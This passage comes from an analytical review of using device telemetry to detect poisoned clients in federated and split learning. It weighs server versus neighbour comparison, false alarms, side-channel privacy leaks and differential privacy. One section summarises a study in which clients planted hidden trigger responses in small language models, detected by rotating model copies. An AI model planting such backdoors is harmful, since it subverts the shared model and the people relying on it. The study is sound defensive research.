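In split learning, the server can inspect its own layers. *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the client runs the first and last layers and the server runs those in between. Clients train one after another, each starting from the model the previous client trained. Two clients with identical data can therefore produce different changes to the model, and poisoned training by one client can affect all the clients that follow.

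After each client's turn, the server saves the state of its layers and uses two scores to compare it with the states left by the other recent clients. One score measures the broad pattern of the changes, which a mathematical transform separates from fine detail. The other measures how sharply the parameters have changed direction. With ten clients, a state passes if it is among the six lowest on both scores. If the latest state fails, the server goes back to the most recent one that passed, and the next client starts from there.

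Rieger and colleagues tested this with ten clients, two of them malicious and trying to plant narrow faults. On CIFAR-10, a small patch of pixels made the undefended model give the attacker's chosen answer every time. With *SafeSplit*, this happened 0.3% of the time, and ordinary accuracy slipped from 66.6% to 66.4%. When the trigger was a striped background behind a car, *SafeSplit* cut the attack's success rate from 59.3% to zero, but ordinary accuracy fell from 66.6% to 62.7%. Part of that loss may come from discarding honest work, because the rule ranks the states against one another and at least four of the ten always fail, even if every client is honest.

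Telemetry might have an advantage in split learning because a client's workload depends little on which client trained before it. Readings from two cameras could therefore be easier to compare than the changes each camera causes in the model. Kuchida's scores separated poisoned from clean devices in split learning, but nobody has tested them alongside a method like *SafeSplit* on the same attack.

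*FLARE* has the only experiment here that measures how much a telemetry-like score adds when the server can already read the updates. Younesi and colleagues removed one part of their scheme at a time while some clients sent random noise. Without the score for attendance and punctuality, the shared model's accuracy fell by an average of 2.75 points. It fell by 5.57 points without the score for distance from other clients, and by 4.16 without the score for consistency with past updates.

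That gain is modest and may not carry over to real devices. All 100 clients were processes on the researchers' own machines, so their response times did not reflect hot processors or weak wireless signals. Removing the random noise that protects clients' privacy should have made detection easier, but in the same test accuracy fell by 1.77 points. A loss of 2.75 points is not much larger, so it is weak evidence that timing matters.

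The case for telemetry is strongest when the server cannot read the update or the update looks ordinary. No one has tested telemetry on updates the server cannot read. Bhaskar and colleagues mention combining their loss reports with secure aggregation only as future work. Kianpisheh and colleagues came closest to testing ordinary-looking updates, since the LIE attack keeps its parameters within the honest range and their detector ignores parameters. But they did not compare their detector with one that reads updates, and the attack did too little damage for the defence to improve accuracy.

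A convincing experiment would use a harmful attack that looks normal, such as a narrow fault or a slow drift. It would test a telemetry detector, an update detector and both together on the same rounds, with the same false-alarm rate. No published experiment described here shows that telemetry produces a better shared model under those conditions.

### One server with a great deal of power

In ordinary federated learning, the server is already a single point of failure, because training stops if it goes down, whether or not it analyses telemetry. Adding a server to a decentralised network would be a greater drawback, because it would create a single point of failure where there was none.

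A faulty detector on the server is a more serious risk, because it affects every client at once. Suppose a new version mistakes afternoon heat for poisoning and excludes every west-facing camera in the country. If neighbours made the same mistake with their own thresholds, the damage would be patchier. Reducing a client's weight, as Bhaskar and colleagues do, limits the harm from false alarms. The operator could also cap how many clients the detector may exclude in one round and have a person review any exclusions beyond the cap.

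The server may be dishonest. Rieger and colleagues exclude this possibility because a server's operator is identifiable, answers for its behaviour and wants a good model, whereas the clients are mostly anonymous. Younesi and colleagues, like Bhaskar and colleagues, assume that the server follows the rules but may try to learn private information from what it receives. These assumptions are reasonable when a company is improving its own cameras, but weaker when competitors train together and one of them runs the server.

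A dishonest operator could use telemetry as an excuse to exclude a rival's camera, claiming that its temperatures were abnormal. The rival could not challenge the decision without seeing the rule and the other cameras' readings. The client-side tests described earlier can reveal that a server is not averaging honestly, but not whether an exclusion was justified. Publishing the detector's rule in advance and giving each client the evidence against it would make exclusions easier to dispute, although the evidence might expose other clients' readings.

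Even an honest operator may gradually go from looking for poisoning to monitoring people. Readings that reveal a dirty lens may also reveal when a shopkeeper switches the camera on, and the operator could use them to check opening hours or compare branches. *FLARE* already scores clients on attendance as well as on their data. The attendance score is meant to penalise clients that rarely take part, but it would also lower the reputation of a shopkeeper who turns the camera off every Sunday, even if all the pictures were correctly labelled.

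Keeping telemetry for a long time makes the server attractive for detecting poisoning, but it also makes the records useful for other purposes. An operator can limit such uses by collecting only the readings the detector needs, fixing their purpose before training starts and deleting them when training ends. However, a server that deletes its raw traces can't reanalyse them later with a better method.

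## How much detection improves when telemetry is pooled

Neighbours and servers should detect poison better than a lone device because they can compare devices, but nobody seems to have measured the improvement. The closest thing to a direct test is in Kuchida's thesis, which compares classifiers with different inputs. The comparison starts with the DCPI, which a device can compute from its own readings, then adds the change-point rate behind it (the CPI) and the shared model's accuracy and loss. The table gives the percentage of client records that each classifier labelled correctly.

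| Inputs | Random forest, federated | Random forest, split | Nearest neighbours, federated | Nearest neighbours, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCPI | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 |
| DCPI and CPI | 77 | 81 | 75 | 77 |
| DCPI, CPI and accuracy | 83 | 76 | 76 | 71 |
| DCPI, CPI, accuracy and loss | 87 | 78 | 73 | 65 |

With all the inputs, the random forest gained ten points in federated learning but lost three in split learning, and the nearest-neighbours classifier did worse in both. In the traffic-sign experiment, which used split learning, the random forest fell from 81% to 79%.

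The CPI adds almost nothing because the DCPI is simply the CPI's distance from a reference value. The ten-point gain came with the shared model's accuracy and loss, which are the same for every client in a round. They can show that a client in the session has poisoned data, but not which one.

That is enough to score well on this dataset. The poisoned sessions had 1, 4, 7 or 10 poisoned boards. A classifier that could work out this number from the shared model's accuracy, but knew nothing about individual boards, would call every board clean when one or four were poisoned and every board poisoned when seven or ten were. It would be right for 90, 60, 70 and 100% of the boards respectively, or 80% on average if the sessions supplied equal numbers of records. That is higher than the 77% from the DCPI alone, even though this classifier never distinguishes between boards in the same session.

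Kuchida's accuracy figures suggest that the real classifiers could have used this shortcut in federated learning. Final accuracy was 59 to 68% in sessions with four poisoned boards and 43 to 60% in those with seven, so a cut-off near 60% separates them almost perfectly. In split learning, the two ranges overlap almost completely (32 to 53% and 33 to 50%). This would explain why only the federated results improved. The shortcut would work less well on records from early rounds, when every model is still inaccurate.

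Extra inputs can also make detection worse. A nearest-neighbours classifier measures the distance between records, and the DCPI varies by only about 0.01, so differences in accuracy and loss will outweigh it unless the inputs are rescaled first. A random forest can use some of its splits on inputs that don't help.

The percentages are labelled accuracy in the tables, but the description of the experiment says the results will be F1 scores, so it is unclear which they are. If they are F1 scores, 77% is much less impressive, because with 55% of the records poisoned, a program that always answered "poisoned" would score 71%.

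No row of the table compares one board's telemetry with another's, but Kuchida's logs would allow that test. For each round, one could subtract the median DCPI of the ten boards from each board's own DCPI, then check whether the result separates poisoned boards from clean ones better than the original score does. The sessions with one or four poisoned boards would be suitable. In the others, most of the boards were poisoned, so the median would mainly reflect poisoned boards.

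### A model of what comparison adds

Without such a test, a simple model can at least show what the benefit depends on. Suppose poisoning makes a camera run 5.3°C hotter, as the heaviest occlusion did in Kuchida's pilot. Shared disturbances, such as the weather, shift the temperatures of all cameras on the street together with a standard deviation of 3°C, and each camera also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1°C. The two noise figures are invented, and 5.3°C is generous because it came from one board whose poisoned runs also took longer.

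Let $\delta$ be the effect of the poison, $s$ the shared disturbance and $e$ the individual noise. A camera that knows its own normal temperature exactly still faces both kinds of noise, so the signal, measured in standard deviations, is

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}} = \frac{5.3}{\sqrt{9+1}} \approx 1.7$$

If the camera instead subtracts the average temperature of $m$ clean neighbours, the shared disturbance cancels out. What remains is the camera's own noise and the noise in the neighbours' average, which shrinks as $m$ grows:

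$$\frac{\delta}{e\sqrt{1+1/m}}$$

The last column of the table assumes bell-shaped noise and a threshold that wrongly flags one clean reading in 1,000.

| Camera 7 compared with | Signal in standard deviations | Poisoned readings caught |
|---|---|---|
| Its own baseline | 1.7 | 8% |
| One clean neighbour | 3.7 | 74% |
| Five clean neighbours | 4.8 | 96% |
| 99 clean clients | 5.3 | 99% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few peers. On these numbers, a server that pools telemetry from a hundred cameras has little advantage over a group of six.

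The result depends on most of the noise being shared. Swapping the two figures, so that individual noise is 3°C and shared noise is 1°C, leaves the signal at 1.7 against the camera's own baseline but lowers it to 1.6 against five neighbours, because subtracting the neighbours' average then adds more noise than it removes. In general, comparison with neighbours helps only if $s^2$ is greater than $e^2/m$.

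The peers must also react to the weather in the same way as the monitored device. Suppose camera 7 has no fan but its neighbours do, and a disturbance that warms them by 2°C warms it by 3°C. Subtracting their average leaves a third of the weather effect in camera 7's reading, and the signal drops from 4.8 to 2.9. With 99 fan-cooled peers it is still 2.9, because averaging more of them doesn't remove the difference in how they respond to the weather.

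Distance can cause the same problem. If camera 7 is compared with five cameras in other cities, where the weather differs, the signal is only 1.5, which is weaker than the signal from its own baseline. A server's large fleet is therefore useful mainly for finding similar cameras, and only if the server has a record of each camera's model, cooling and location.

### Faulty machines in data centres

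Companies that train large models already use this kind of comparison to find faulty hardware. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that ByteDance ran for more than a year on training jobs that used up to 1,500 machines. For each kind of reading, such as processor use, the system smooths the data and adds up the distances between each machine's recent readings and every other machine's. If the same machine remains the outlier for about four minutes, the system raises an alarm and replaces the machine.

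In tests on faults that engineers had confirmed by hand, 90% of Minder's alarms were correct, and it found 88% of the faults. A fixed threshold would have worked badly, because normal readings depend on the job. A graphics processor at 70°C may be healthy in a job that runs it at a high clock speed but faulty in one that runs it slowly. When Deng and colleagues gave the detector more kinds of reading, it found more faults but raised more false alarms, so collecting everything a device can measure isn't necessarily an improvement.

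These results show that comparing peers can work at scale, but the conditions are much easier than on a street. The machines in each job have the same type of graphics processor and network card, and the software divides the work evenly among them. The faults are also much easier to spot than mud on a lens. For example, when a training process crashes, that machine's processor use drops sharply while the other machines keep working.

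Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports on a cluster of 63 machines. When a connection between graphics processors failed, the affected machine's processor interrupts fell from about 300,000 every 30 seconds to between 70,000 and 100,000, while its peers' barely changed. Even so, none of the 751 readings that Lablup examined was the best indicator for all ten failures it analysed. A camera training on half-covered pictures doesn't crash, so its telemetry should differ from its neighbours' by much less.

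### When the neighbours are bad too

In the model, all the neighbours were clean. If one of the five is as badly poisoned as camera 7, their average rises by about 1.1°C and the signal falls from 4.8 to 3.9. Poisoning would affect a median less, but only while most of the group is clean.

Suppose 20% of a large fleet is malicious. Across the whole fleet, honest clients have a comfortable majority. In a group of five drawn at random, the chance of at least three malicious members is

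$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{5-k} \approx 0.058$$

About 5.8% of such groups have a malicious majority, compared with 0.4% of groups of 15. The temperature model does not capture this advantage of larger groups, because five peers were already enough to cancel the effect of the weather.

Those percentages are for malicious clients scattered at random. For example, a ring of 100 cameras might include 20 malicious ones, with each camera comparing itself with the two on each side, making a group of five. With random placement, about two honest cameras will be in groups with a malicious majority. If the 20 are all next to one another, no honest camera will be in such a group, because none has more than two malicious neighbours. But if an attacker arranges the 20 in pairs, with two honest cameras between one pair and the next, 18 honest cameras will be in groups with a malicious majority.

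Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) warn in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* that tests which place malicious clients arbitrarily can make a decentralised defence look too strong, whereas placement does not matter when a server averages all clients equally. Random placement is still a common assumption. *FedSharp* (2026), for instance, proposes a defence for clients arranged in a ring and places the malicious ones uniformly at random.

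Clients can make the attacker's placement matter less by choosing new peers at random in every round. El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025) designed such a training method in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*. Each client requests parameters from its chosen peers, so a malicious client can't push its parameters on everyone. For 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and 15 peers per client, they calculated that the worst group of 16 (a client and its peers) in 200 rounds would contain seven malicious members. With more than ten malicious clients, they could no longer count on an honest majority in every group. Larger networks need few extra peers. In a simulation of 100,000 clients, 10% of them malicious, 30 random peers per client were enough to keep an honest majority in every group for 200 rounds.

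El Mrini and colleagues compared parameters and assumed that any client can contact any other equally easily. For telemetry, a drawback of random peers is that they may not share camera 7's weather. Redrawing small groups also spreads the risk of a bad group across cameras without removing it. With fixed groups of five, 5.8% of groups are bad in every round. If each camera draws a new group every round, it has a 91% chance of landing in at least one bad group over 40 rounds, though most of its groups will be good. That is tolerable if one bad comparison only reduces a camera's weight for a round, but not if it expels the camera.

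### Too many false alarms

Pooling telemetry from a large fleet produces more false alarms than true ones, even if everyone is honest. Most cameras are clean, so a modest error rate among them produces more alarms than the few poisoned cameras can.

Suppose five of 100 clients have poisoned data, and a detector catches 81% of poisoned clients and correctly clears 81% of clean ones. The 81% is the random forest's best result on the DCPI alone with the waste pictures, but Kuchida doesn't report separate rates for poisoned and clean clients. In one round, the detector would raise about four correct alarms ($5 \times 0.81$) and 18 false ones ($95 \times 0.19$). Excluding every flagged client would therefore remove more than four clean clients for each poisoned one. The balance in the thesis was much easier for the classifiers, because more than half of the records from poisoned sessions came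 from poisoned clients.

Waiting for several rounds should help. If the errors were independent, the results over five rounds would be as follows.

| Rule for flagging a client | Poisoned clients flagged, out of 5 | Clean clients flagged, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm in a single round | 4.1 | 18.1 |
| Alarms in at least three of five rounds | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Alarms in at least four of five rounds | 3.8 | 0.5 |

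A majority vote leaves about five correct alarms and five false ones. Requiring four alarms out of five misses one more poisoned camera but removes nearly all the false alarms.

Real rounds are not independent, however. A camera with a clogged fan today will probably have one tomorrow, and the camera by the bottle bank photographs mostly glass in every round. Suppose ten of the 95 clean cameras have a lasting quirk that always triggers the detector, while random errors cause the other eight or so false alarms in each round. A majority vote over five rounds removes almost all the random errors but still flags the ten, so it ends with about 11 false alarms instead of the five expected if rounds were independent. Requiring four or even five alarms would still flag those ten cameras.

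Flags can concentrate heavily on the same few devices. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of all exclusions from training jobs over 73 days. The exclusions included operators' precautions as well as confirmed faults, so these three machines may well have been less reliable than the rest. But an operator who counted each exclusion as independent evidence would have been too confident.

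Comparing devices with their peers doesn't remove a lasting peculiarity of a single healthy device either. A camera's own history can help if its baseline already includes the peculiarity. This is another reason to compare changes from each device's baseline, as suggested earlier for devices with different hardware.

Even a detector built for a well-controlled data centre raises many false alarms. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to find slow machines in large training jobs. The system compares each machine with others in the same job and flags a machine only if several readings stay abnormal over consecutive periods. It still wrongly flagged 12.4% of healthy machines and missed 7.8% of degraded ones. At those rates, a detector checking 100 clients, five of them poisoned, would raise about 12 false alarms and five correct ones.

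Liu and colleagues manage this by treating a flag as a reason to investigate. If the machine isn't slowing the job down, it keeps working under closer observation. If it slows the job by about 10%, the operators wait to replace it until the job next saves its progress. Only a slowdown of 20% or more leads to immediate replacement. A machine that Guard has withdrawn runs test workloads for one or two hours before it can return.

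The operator of a street of cameras could run an equivalent second check by having a flagged camera train briefly on a small set of pictures known to be clean. If its readings remained abnormal, the cause would probably be the hardware or other software. If they returned to normal, the camera's own pictures would be the more likely cause, and someone could inspect the lens. This check would separate two explanations that look the same in a processor log, but nobody has tested it on poisoned devices, and a passing cloud could spoil it.

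### Devices that come and go

Voting over five rounds also requires a client to take part in five rounds. Behfar and Mortier argue in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) that detectors based on each client's history fail when clients join irregularly.

If a client joins each of $T$ rounds with probability $q$, the number of rounds it joins follows a binomial distribution with mean $qT$. With 20 rounds and a 20% chance of joining each one, the mean is four, and 63% of clients join fewer than five rounds, so the server could not complete a five-round vote on most of them.

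In Behfar and Mortier's analysis, the number of observations that a detector needs depends on how large the poison's effect, $\mu$, is compared with the noise, $\sigma$. If the operator accepts 5% false alarms and 20% missed cases, the number is about

$$7.8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2$$

and stricter limits on either error raise it. An effect as large as the noise requires eight observations, and one half as large requires 32. A client that joins a fifth of the rounds would need about 160 rounds to supply those 32, by which time training might be over.

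In the temperature model, detection would take three observations if a camera were compared with its own baseline, but only one if it were compared with five clean neighbours. The three would have to come from days with unrelated weather, because readings from the same heatwave share the same error. When clients rarely take part in training, it is therefore more useful to compare those that train together than to compare each with its own past.

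Behfar and Mortier avoid individual histories with Multi-Model Rotation, which inspects models instead of telemetry. The server trains several copies of a model, each on a different random group of clients, then measures how far the copies drift apart and compares their losses on a shared set of test prompts. If one copy becomes an outlier, the server looks for the cause among the clients that trained it. Since the groups change and can overlap, a client that keeps contributing to abnormal copies becomes a suspect. Kuchida could not use the global loss to single out a client in this way, because the same ten boards trained in every round.

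In a simulation, 100 clients fine-tuned small language models, and some tried to plant a hidden response to particular phrases. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a poisoned case higher than a clean one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. When clients joined a fifth of the rounds, Multi-Model Rotation had an AUC between about 0.75 and 0.9, while the AUC of a detector based on earlier updates fell to about 0.55.

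This evidence supports the argument less than it appears to. To run the history-based detector, Behfar and Mortier filled each missing round with a copy of the client's latest update, which may have made changes harder to detect. That detector also did little better when clients joined half the rounds, although it should have recovered if missing rounds were its main problem. Multi-Model Rotation also did badly against attacks that shifted the model slowly, with an AUC typically between 0.3 and 0.45, worse than guessing. When only 5% of clients were malicious and clients joined a fifth of the rounds, its results varied greatly between repeated runs.

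The binomial argument holds without that experiment and applies to any detector that needs repeated telemetry from the same device. Intermittent participation also affects comparison among neighbours more than comparison at a server. If every camera independently joins a fifth of the rounds, a camera with four neighbours will have none to compare itself with in 41% of the rounds it joins. A server with 100 clients could still compare that camera with about 20 others in a typical round. Neighbouring phones that all train while charging overnight would be less affected, because they would tend to take part at the same time.

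## What shared telemetry gives away

Comparing camera 7 with other cameras means sharing its readings with someone other than its owner. Those readings can reveal poisoning only if the way the camera runs depends on its pictures, and a recipient can use the same dependence to learn about the pictures. If the DCPI works, a neighbour who sees camera 7's score rise learns that its pictures have changed. Telemetry that detects poisoning better will therefore tend to reveal more about honest shops too.

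Researchers have studied such leaks mostly as side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from by-products of a computation, such as its timing or power use. Many of these attacks need much finer measurements than a camera would upload, so a leak in the laboratory doesn't always mean that a summary sent once a round would leak too.

### Recognising the device

Summary statistics are enough to reveal what hardware a device has. In *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2021) repeatedly timed a random-number function, in microseconds, on 55 Raspberry Pis of four models, all running the same software. They reduced every 1,000 runs to 13 statistics, such as the mean, median and maximum, and trained a small neural network to identify the Raspberry Pi model from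 those alone. The network made 15 errors in about 550,000 test records, an accuracy above 0.9999. In the paper's example from a Pi 4, the 1,000 runs took about four milliseconds in total.

The four models have different processors, so the accuracy isn't surprising. A camera that reported its training time per picture once a round would probably reveal its model too. The company that supplied the camera already knows the model, but a stranger who learned it could look up the camera's known security flaws.

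Telling apart two boards of the same model is harder. In *Device behavioural blueprint (DB2)*, Selvam, Haque and colleagues (2026) did this with Raspberry Pis, whose processor and real-time clock keep time with different crystals that never agree exactly. They compared the two clocks over windows of 120 seconds and counted the processor's cycles, instructions and cache misses (occasions when data were not in its fast memory). They trained the system on records from six restarts of each board, adjusted its settings on two more and tested it on the last two. The F1 score, averaged over the boards, was 0.957. The system also rejected unfamiliar boards 99% of the time, but it wrongly rejected about 8% of records from known boards.

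These were exact counts, and the researchers fixed the processor's speed and kept other programs off the core they were measuring. They calculated statistics over 10 to 200 windows, which took between 20 minutes and almost seven hours to measure. A single summary of load and temperature would almost certainly not distinguish camera 7 from identical cameras. A server that kept every summary could calculate similar statistics after enough rounds, though nobody seems to have tried this with ordinary telemetry from a busy camera. If this worked, the operator could link a camera's old records to its new ones even if each camera got a new random name every month.

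### Recognising the training job

Coarse readings can show that a machine is training a model. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from other work with 98% accuracy, using nine standard graphics processor readings taken once a second. When a device sends a summary at the end of a training round, the summary's arrival alone reveals that the device has been training.

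An outsider can also learn something about the model from encrypted network traffic. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, ran all the clients and the server on a single computer and recorded the size, direction and timing of individual packets. They tried to distinguish convolutional networks, which usually process images, from recurrent networks, which process sequences. A random forest classified all 23 test recordings correctly, and two other classifiers each made one mistake. The convolutional networks had trained on pictures and the recurrent ones on sunspot records, so the classifiers may have recognised the task or the size of the model instead of the type of network.

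*FLARE: A Wireless Side-Channel Fingerprinting Attack on Federated Learning* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment over real Wi-Fi connections. (It is unrelated to the reputation scheme also called *FLARE*.) Two laptops and a small Nvidia computer did the training while an eavesdropper at the access point recorded their traffic. Using 250 to 300 seconds of traffic, the eavesdropper identified the model family with an F1 score above 98%. The score was at most 91% when the traffic could also come from unfamiliar kinds of model.

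Both attacks recorded every packet but relied at least partly on summary statistics. A summary that included the total number of bytes sent would indicate roughly how large the model is. A parameter usually takes up four bytes, so an eight-megabyte upload suggests a model with two million parameters, about the size of Kuchida's waste classifier. In ordinary federated learning, this matters only if an outsider sees the summary, because every client already has the model.

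### From workload to people and pictures

Processor activity can also reveal what a device's owner is doing. In *PerfWeb*, Gulmezoglu, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2017) used a program to read a computer's event counters while someone opened a website in Chrome's private mode. The program took about 10,000 readings a second from each of three counters. After one second, a neural network could identify which of 30 websites was open 86.3% of the time. On an ARM processor, the type found in most phones, another classifier reached 84% from five seconds of readings. The program could also identify which of ten Amazon pages someone had opened, with 64% accuracy.

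A round's average would leak much less. A page loads within seconds, and a five-minute average mixes it with everything else the processor did. Even a raw trace with a reading every ten seconds might include only one reading from a page load, or none. Gulmezoglu and colleagues suggest slower sampling and added noise as defences. They also describe earlier attacks that recognised websites from processor load, memory use or power, so leaving out the specialised counters doesn't make a fine-grained trace safe. The risk is greater for a phone, which people use for many things, than for a camera that only sorts litter.

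More worryingly, telemetry could reveal the training pictures. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a particular picture tries to find out whether it was in the training data. A shopkeeper might care about this if the picture showed a customer. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, connected a probe to two kinds of small processor to measure how much power each used while classifying the picture. The attack reached an AUC of 0.907, where guessing gives 0.5.

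That result came from a model that had memorised its training data, with 94% accuracy on the pictures it had trained on and 19% on new ones. A model that recognised 92% of new handwritten digits leaked much less, with an AUC of 0.62 on the same processor. The attacker also needed physical access to the device and an identical one to practise on. The probe took 105 million samples a second, which is more than a billion between telemetry readings ten seconds apart, so a summary of processor load could not carry that signal.

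Coarser measurements can still reveal information about an input when the amount of work depends on it. *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the machine-learning library PyTorch took different amounts of time for different inputs, which an attacker could use to infer the class of a user's input. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes a similar attack on programs that save time by skipping multiplications by zero. Sanjaya and Mishra also mention an attack on phones in which ordinary energy readings revealed whether an input was in the training data, because the model did less work on some inputs.

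Those attacks observed finished models processing particular inputs. A training round processes many pictures, thousands of times in all, so small differences between pictures should mostly average out. But the number of pictures can still be calculated from the training time. If camera 7 trains for 250 seconds and makes five passes over its pictures, at 0.1 seconds per picture per pass, it has 500 pictures. When the camera photographs each item that a customer throws away, that number shows how busy the shop has been.

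With plain averaging, the server learns how many pictures each camera trained on even without telemetry, because that number determines the camera's weight in the average. Secure aggregation can hide the number. Each camera multiplies its parameters by its number of pictures before encrypting them, and the server learns only the totals it needs for the weighted average. Telemetry that included total training time would still reveal the number. Reporting only the time per picture avoids this, unless the server can measure how long the round takes.

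### Who receives the readings

When the analysis stays on the device, nobody outside receives any readings. Other programs on the same device may still be able to read them, as in *PerfWeb*, so a phone should restrict access to its training log.

Sending a verdict reveals information, which is why Brunner and Montuoro's manufacturer would want to keep an alarm to itself. Withholding it doesn't solve the problem, because the server, and perhaps an eavesdropper, will detect the missing update. A camera could hide its verdict from the eavesdropper by encrypting it and sending a message of the same size in every round, whether or not there was an alarm. The server or neighbour that decrypts the message would still have access to the verdict.

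Neighbours each see only a few cameras, but they may be strangers or competitors, and they can combine the readings with what they see from the pavement. Choosing new peers in each round changes the exposure without reducing it. Suppose each of 100 cameras asks four random others for their summaries in every round. After 40 rounds, the chance that a particular camera has received at least one summary from camera 7 is

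$$1-\left(\frac{95}{99}\right)^{40} \approx 0.81$$

| Who compares the readings | Recipients of camera 7's summaries | Summaries each recipient has after 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Camera 7 itself | 0 | 0 |
| Four fixed neighbours | 4 | 40 |
| Four random peers per round | About 80 | About 2 |
| The server | 1 | 40, plus those of every other camera |

Sharing with random peers is better if the danger comes from long records, as in the work by Selvam and colleagues, while sharing with fixed neighbours is better if a single summary already reveals too much, such as that a shop was closed. A server has one identifiable operator who can sign a contract, but its archive covers the whole fleet, and one break-in could expose all of it.

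Publishing telemetry in a shared ledger exposes it to every participant, possibly permanently. Even the hashes suggested earlier, which commit cameras to their readings before they reveal them, can expose those readings. Four whole-number readings between 0 and 100 have about 104 million possible combinations, so a computer could quickly hash them all and find the one that matches. Adding a long random number to the summary before hashing it prevents this, but participants can still see the readings once the camera reveals the summary.

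### Hiding a camera in a total

Secure aggregation could protect telemetry as it protects parameters, by showing the server only the total for all the cameras. With 100 cameras, a 20-point rise in camera 7's load raises the average by 0.2 points. The operator would not notice so small a change, which protects the shopkeeper's privacy but also hides the dirty lens.

Comparing totals across rounds can also reveal one device's load. If ten cameras have a total load of 700, and the other nine total 630 when camera 7 is away, camera 7's load was probably about 70. Real loads vary between rounds, but the operator could average many comparisons. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) shows that a comparable problem affects parameters. A server or client that follows the protocol and sees only the shared model in each round can still learn accurate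 facts about one client, such as whether its data include particular examples. The paper notes that secure aggregation gives a weaker guarantee than differential privacy but doesn't make the model less accurate.

### Noise that hides the poison too

Differential privacy limits how much an output can depend on any one contributor. Let $M$ be a method that adds random noise, and let $x$ and $x'$ be two inputs that differ only in one contributor's data. For every set $S$ of possible outputs, the method must satisfy

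$$P[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\, P[M(x') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller privacy parameter $\epsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ allows a small probability that the protection fails. The Laplace mechanism provides this protection with $\delta = 0$ by adding noise from a sharply peaked distribution with scale $\Delta/\epsilon$, where the sensitivity $\Delta$ is the most that one contributor can change the true answer.

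Suppose camera 7 adds noise to its processor load before sending it, so that not even the recipient learns the true figure. The load can be anywhere from 0 to 100, so $\Delta$ is 100. With $\epsilon = 1$, the scale is 100 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ times that, or 141. The noise would hide a rise from 70 to 90. Averaging 100 such reports reduces the noise to 14, because the errors partly cancel, but the average doesn't identify a camera.

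The table's last column gives the share of 20-point rises that a detector would catch if it wrongly flagged 5% of clean cameras. The calculation assumes that clean cameras have a true load of exactly 70, which favours the detector.

| Privacy parameter | Noise in one report | Noise in the average of 100 | Rises caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,414 | 141 | 5.1% |
| 1 | 141 | 14 | 6.1% |
| 10 | 14 | 1.4 | 37% |

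Flagging cameras at random would catch 5% of the poisoned ones, so the detector is almost worthless in the first two rows. Under the privacy guarantee, no output may be more than $e^{\epsilon}$ times as likely for one reading as for another. With $\epsilon = 1$ and 5% false alarms, no detector using a single report can therefore catch more than 13.6% of poisoned cameras, however strongly the poison affects the load. At $\epsilon = 10$, detection improves because the guarantee is very weak, allowing a ratio of about 22,000.

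Waiting for more rounds doesn't remove the conflict either. Averaging 40 reports reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 141 to 22, but under the standard rule for combining privacy guarantees, the total privacy parameter rises from 1 to 40. Keeping the total at 1 would require a standard deviation of about 5,700 in each report.

A camera can reduce the noise by reporting a narrower range. If it replaces every load below 60 with 60 and every load above 90 with 90, the sensitivity falls to 30 and the noise falls to 42, which is still twice the rise.

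The conflict seems less severe with parameters. *Can Differential Privacy Hinder Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning?* (2025) describes simulations with ten clients, up to three of them malicious, on two network traffic datasets and one of handwritten digits. The attackers flipped labels or reversed the signs of their parameters, and every client added noise to its update. The server measured each update's distance from the average, split the clients into two groups by that distance and treated the smaller group as malicious.

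With a privacy parameter of 0.1, this method's gap between malicious and honest clients shrank by 48% on one set of traffic and 81% on the other, though the study concludes that the method still works under strong noise. For a separate measure, based on signs of an attack in the shared model's errors, the gap shrank by 33% and 41% compared with a privacy parameter of 10. In a test of its sensitivity, the method barely identified a client with 5% bad data.

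The study also argues that noise matters less in larger models because its effect on the distance score falls as the number of parameters rises. But the score divides the distance by the number of parameters, so the poison's effect falls in the same way if the poison shifts every parameter by a similar amount. Larger networks did remain more accurate under noise and label flipping, but their accuracy doesn't measure how well the detector works.

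A better reason the distances might remain useful is that independent noise across thousands of parameters adds nearly the same distance to every client, so an unusual update can still stand out. A telemetry summary with four readings doesn't have this advantage, so success with noisy parameters is weak evidence that noisy telemetry would work.

### Checking readings that the server cannot see

Cryptography can test a hidden value without revealing it. In a range proof, for example, a client proves that an encrypted number lies between two limits without revealing anything else about it. Functional encryption lets the holder of a special key learn the result of one calculation on encrypted data but not the data itself. *Can Differential Privacy Hinder Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning?* lists one such detector, VFEFL, which uses functional encryption to validate updates, and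 rates its privacy as strong but its computation as heavy.

Such a protocol could in principle check telemetry. The server might publish a normal range for the round and ask each camera to prove that its load was within it. Only the cameras that failed would reveal anything. A few readings are also much easier to handle than two million parameters.

However, the proof would give much less protection for telemetry than for parameters. When a protocol limits the size of an update, it checks the same numbers that enter the average, which limits the harm a dishonest owner can do. Processor load doesn't enter the average, so a dishonest owner could encrypt a false load of 70, prove that it was within the range, and still send poisoned parameters. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, might prevent the false reading if it measured the load itself.

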